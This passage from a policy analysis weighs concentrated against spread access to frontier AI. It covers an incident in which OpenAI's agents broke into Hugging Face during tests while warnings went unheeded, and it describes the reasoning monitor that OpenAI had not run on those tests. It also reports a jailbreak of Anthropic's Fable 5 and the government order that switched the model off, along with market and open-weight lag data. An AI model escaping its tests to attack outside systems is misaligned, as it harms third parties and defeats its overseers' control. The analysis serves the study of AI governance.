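Giving more companies access to the research model would not have prevented any of this, and might have led to similar accidents elsewhere. OpenAI lacked a way for one team's warning to reach people with the authority to stop the tests. It has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider with access to the May observations might have pressed OpenAI to act sooner, although OpenAI could have fixed its procedures without one.

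OpenAI already had a system that checks its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the attack. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings came earlier, so the reviewers cannot say much about them.

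Hugging Face's response gives stronger support for spreading access to defensive tools. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many containing real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that it said would normally take days.

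Vetted access to a commercial model could also have solved that problem, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for cyber defenders. But a defender needs such access before an attack, when nobody knows who the next victim will be. Using a commercial model would also have meant sending the stolen credentials and other evidence to an outside supplier, possibly OpenAI, whose agents were attacking Hugging Face.

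Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, concluded from the incident that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, in a comment that OpenAI (2026) published alongside its own account. His company's business depends on open models, and the incident supports only part of his claim. An open-weight model helped the victim, but OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the attacking models' abilities soon, and anyone could then run such an attack on purpose.

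### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, the US government had stopped two models within hours of raising its concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been public since 9 June 2026. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a call with the White House about something else, and that officials referred him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also contacted officials.

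Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) includes conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived early that evening. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

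Officials gave several reasons. They feared that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. Trust was already low. Officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that these included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked.

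Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed no abilities that other public models lacked. It argued that no developer could release a new model if every such flaw justified a recall. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Anthropic's later tests supported its account of the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government had overreacted. However, Anthropic chose both the tests and the expert, and the government has not published an analysis to compare with them.

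On 26 June officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is. The filter did not address foreign nationals, the subject of the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it is unclear what satisfied the Commerce Department on that point.

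Customers lost the models for up to 18 days. This hurt defenders who needed Mythos more than it hurt ordinary users, who could switch to another model. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an attack. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, their ability to stop the model within hours would have been valuable. They could not have recalled an open-weight model.

The process is easier to criticise than the pause. Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce secretary on 18 June to ask what evidence and criteria he had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers designed for other purposes. Here too, a short pause that only a court or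 an independent panel could extend would have let the secretary act just as quickly while having someone else review the evidence.

OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw signs of a real danger on 27 June and let the tests continue. In each case, one organisation decided alone and could have been too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Dependence on one supplier or one team

A developer can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the programming tool Windsurf's access to its models, with less than five days' notice according to Windsurf's chief executive. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase did not go ahead, and Anthropic restored full access after Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

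In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its programming tool. It made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it described as standard practice in the industry. A developer can therefore refuse a rival commercial access and still let it test for dangers. But Anthropic decided what counted as a safety evaluation and could have withdrawn the exception.

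OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026 after SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, bought the programming tool Cursor. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. This gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, far longer than Windsurf had. A developer of programming tools can usually switch to another model with some work, but a hospital's security team could not if it had built its procedures around the only model good enough for the job. The team might lose access to that model just because the hospital's software supplier changed owners.

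Safety research can depend on a single organisation too. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

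Some of the team's work survived. It had published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, so other researchers could continue them. In the following months, OpenAI published further work by former members, including a model trained to find mistakes in code. In the same month that he left OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research. His move took expertise to a competitor without a formal sharing agreement, and was possible only because another company wanted the research done. If there had been only a single national project, he might have had nowhere comparable to go.

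OpenAI's management could disband the team because it controlled the team's money, computers and staff. An outside body with its own funding would have been harder to close, but would have had less access to OpenAI's models. The case therefore supports having several funders of safety research more clearly than it supports having several developers of frontier models.

### Why the number of incidents proves little

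The table sorts the cases by what the organisations shared and what went wrong.

| Case | What outsiders received | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Queries, for selected organisations and contractors | A contractor's control of its access |
| Misconfigured evaluations, 2026 | Models to test, for an outside company | The separation of practice networks from the internet |
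| Mass querying | Queries, for the public | Detection of false accounts |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | No access to the main model | OpenAI's containment, monitoring and internal warnings |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Access, but no say in ending it | Continuity of service, and review of the government's decision |
| Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor, 2025–26 | Access on the supplier's terms | Continuity once the customer belonged to a rival or was one |
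| Superalignment team, 2024 | Published research | OpenAI's commitment to the team |

Counting the incidents in the table is a poor way to choose between spreading and concentrating access, because it includes only cases that somebody disclosed. These became public because an intruder's group approached a journalist, a victim made an announcement, or Anthropic searched its own records. A company that does not search its records will not find such incidents to disclose, and a company with sole control of a model can often keep an accident secret if it harms nobody outside the company. This probably makes concentrated control look safer than it is. Failures under shared access can also stay hidden, since a recipient who loses a password may prefer not to tell the developer.

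Incident databases do not solve the problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines the cases at three developers, while *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's part again. Adding up the entries would count some events twice and treat three companies' accidents as one.

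The number of holders who had no incident is also missing. Even a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose fifty organisations use a model for six months. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, there is a 78 per cent chance that none will leak it in those six months. If each has a 5 per cent chance, there is still a 28 per cent chance of no leak. Six months without a leak is therefore not enough to tell a fairly safe programme from one that is several times more dangerous.

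Some cases also support both sides. Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5 because it had access to the model, which favours spreading access. The government could switch the model off in one evening because a single company ran it. Whether this counts for or against concentration depends on whether one thinks the government was right to do so.

Anthropic's search of its test records is unusual because it produced a rate of incidents as well as a count. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers only one company's tests and does not reflect how much harm each incident did, which can vary widely. But if regulators required every developer to make the same search and report how many runs it examined, even when it found nothing,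 they could begin to compare in-house testing with testing by outsiders.

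## Measurements of concentration and surveys of opinion

The benefit of spreading access further depends partly on how concentrated advanced AI already is. The available measures give conflicting results, ranging from one dominant company to a crowded field.

### Turnover at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model takes the lead when it scores higher than every earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and all for less than 100 days.

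Competition between companies was less fierce than this suggests, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. A later Epoch AI table of scores and release dates shows 18 successive leading models, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in the lead. Going by the release dates, OpenAI led for about 86 per cent of the time between March 2023 and June 2026, including seven months in a row in 2025 when four of its models led in turn.

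Some of the changes may not be real, because the margin of error on each score is several points. Fable 5 trails OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 points in the earlier table and leads it by 0.8 in the later one. The leader also depends on the skill being measured. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

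The number of developers near the frontier depends even more on the cutoff used. The table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026. The last column converts the gap into months, based on the leading score's rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
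| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |

Two developers were within 5 points of the top, and eight were within 10. Two may be the better count for a theory of racing, in which a team matters if it might win. Eight is more relevant to a customer who needs to replace a model that a supplier has withdrawn, because a system seven months behind may be good enough. But all eight developers answer to either the American or the Chinese government.

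### Computing power and revenue

Computing power is concentrated in a different set of companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by April 2026 five hyperscalers, companies that run enormous data centres, owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Their capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This spending makes it harder for a newcomer to buy enough computing power to compete. Producing a leading model takes more than owning chips, and a developer can rent them, but it then depends on the chips' owner, which may also be a competitor.

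Ranking developers by revenue can also produce a different leader from ranking them by use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion. Yet in April Epoch AI had found that far fewer people used Claude than ChatGPT. Businesses that pay for programming work probably explain much of the difference. Calculating market shares would require comparable figures from every developer, which are hard to get. Cloutier and colleagues complain that others had inflated their revenue figures.

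Even exact market shares would not measure political power. A developer with modest sales could have great influence if an army or a tax office used its model, and a developer with a billion users might still have to obey a regulator. Sales figures also would not show hidden loyalties or exclusive access, the main dangers in the argument about AI-enabled coups.

### How far behind open-weight models are

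The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is the most direct measure of the exclusivity window, because nobody can withhold a capability once it is available in a downloadable model. In November 2024, TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported Epoch AI's estimate that open models were about a year behind. Epoch AI's estimate was three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated it to four.

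These figures are less exact than they look, because Edwards and Emberson also give the average gap as 8 index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Policymakers should probably plan for a gap of about four to seven months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the company network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.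 It treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

AISI warns that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. A biology model, for example, might depend on data that few developers have, and the lag there could be much longer or shorter. AISI also says that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its own cyber index at 6 to 7 months, so the lag may have stopped shrinking, though the two organisations used different tests.

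A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI, an American government testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag also varies across the stages of an attack. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which models looked for one common type of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best Claude model scored 37 per cent. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

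That advantage may be shrinking too. In a later test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model 81 per cent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with one of OpenAI's models, so an attacker could make several attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

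### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If defenders take six months on average to protect themselves, as in Commey's model of withholding, 81 per cent would finish within a ten-month window, 69 per cent within seven months and 49 per cent within four. Late access reduces these chances further. Project Glasswing's second group joined eight weeks after the first, and a defender that gets access two months into a four-month window has only a 28 per cent chance of finishing in time. When the window is short, admitting defenders quickly can therefore matter as much as keeping the model from everyone else.

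To someone worried about a coup by those with exclusive access, on the other hand, even a short window may be too long.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, and again in September, and found no detectable rise in the share who said they had experienced a cyber incident. This is mild evidence against the most alarming predictions of a surge in attacks. But a survey of individuals can miss attacks on companies and thefts that victims have not discovered, and three months is a short time for criminals to change their methods.

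### Whether the window will lengthen

Developers may decide to keep their best models for themselves. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that their incentive to do so depends on how far ahead they are. One or two companies far ahead would do best by selling access to their models at a high price. Several evenly matched companies would earn little from selling access and would have to compete on the products they build with their models. A company with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026, might do best by reserving its newest model for its own products, because a customer with the same model could build a rival product.

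Such a developer would lose much of its income from selling access, which would be awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. It would also give its closest rival a chance to take those customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His intent is clear, but the statement doesn't bind OpenAI any more than its founding promises about openness did.

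If developers held back their best models, the published lag would be misleading, because open models would appear to catch up with the closed models on sale while falling further behind those in private use. Some gap between private and public models already exists. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners nine weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public, and Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. An outside evaluator could measure the gap by running the same tests on each company's best internal and best public models every few months and publishing only the difference.

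The window could also lengthen if the followers stop publishing weights. In 2024 observers expected Meta's next Llama model to narrow the gap. But in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an interface, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3.7-Max in May, according to Epoch AI's table. The measured lag now depends largely on whether a few Chinese developers keep releasing the weights of their best models. A policy change in Beijing could suddenly lengthen the window, even if American companies changed nothing.

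New training methods might reduce concentration. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how a developer can train one model at several sites. Each site trains its own copy on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods cut the communication between sites, often by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

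Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates many sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This helps large developers work around local electricity shortages while keeping control of the training. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small firms contribute computers and no central body runs the project. If this worked at the frontier, it would reduce concentration but also leave nobody with the authority to stop a dangerous model.

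When Kryś and colleagues wrote, decentralised training was far behind the leading models. The largest decentralised projects had trained models of about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and these performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. One of them, INTELLECT-1, scored 100 on the Epoch index in November 2024, when the leading model scored 137. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improved method and have far more chips to use it on.

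### How 272 experts ranked the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

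Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all averaged 3.49, so the order among the four means little. Participants put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18 per cent if governments and companies carried on as they were. Only two of the five most severe risks had higher figures (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, at about 21 per cent each).

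Participants also estimated the risks if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from 17 to 7 per cent, but the estimated chance from power centralisation fell only from 18 to 11 per cent. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. The comparison is rough because participants may have imagined different precautions.

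The 18 per cent is an average of widely varying opinions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 25 per cent. Saeri and colleagues list power centralisation among the risks on which experts disagreed most, since there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Participants agreed more about who would suffer, and met the study's strict standard of consensus, for instance, that users of AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. When all participants could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

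The choice of participants probably raised the estimates. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk, and some put themselves forward. They rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and people tend to study what worries them. About 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and 68 per cent were men. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than people with a good record in forecasting. Participants gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

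The category also covers both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a participant worried about a coup and another worried about inequality could give the same answer.

Specialists cannot speak for the public on who should control advanced AI, and the results of a public poll would depend heavily on its wording. Someone who agrees that "the government should control AI" may want a regulator that can stop a dangerous model, or may want only the state to have such a model. A useful poll would have separate questions on who should be able to use the most capable models, who should inspect them and who should decide on their release.

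Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work. Participants held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but this does not show whether they wanted more developers, fewer, or the same number under stricter rules. Someone who ranks power centralisation as a serious risk might favour releasing model weights, breaking up large companies or creating an international project with shared votes. Participants were at least as worried about weapons and cyberattacks, which many people give as the reason for keeping the most capable models in few hands.
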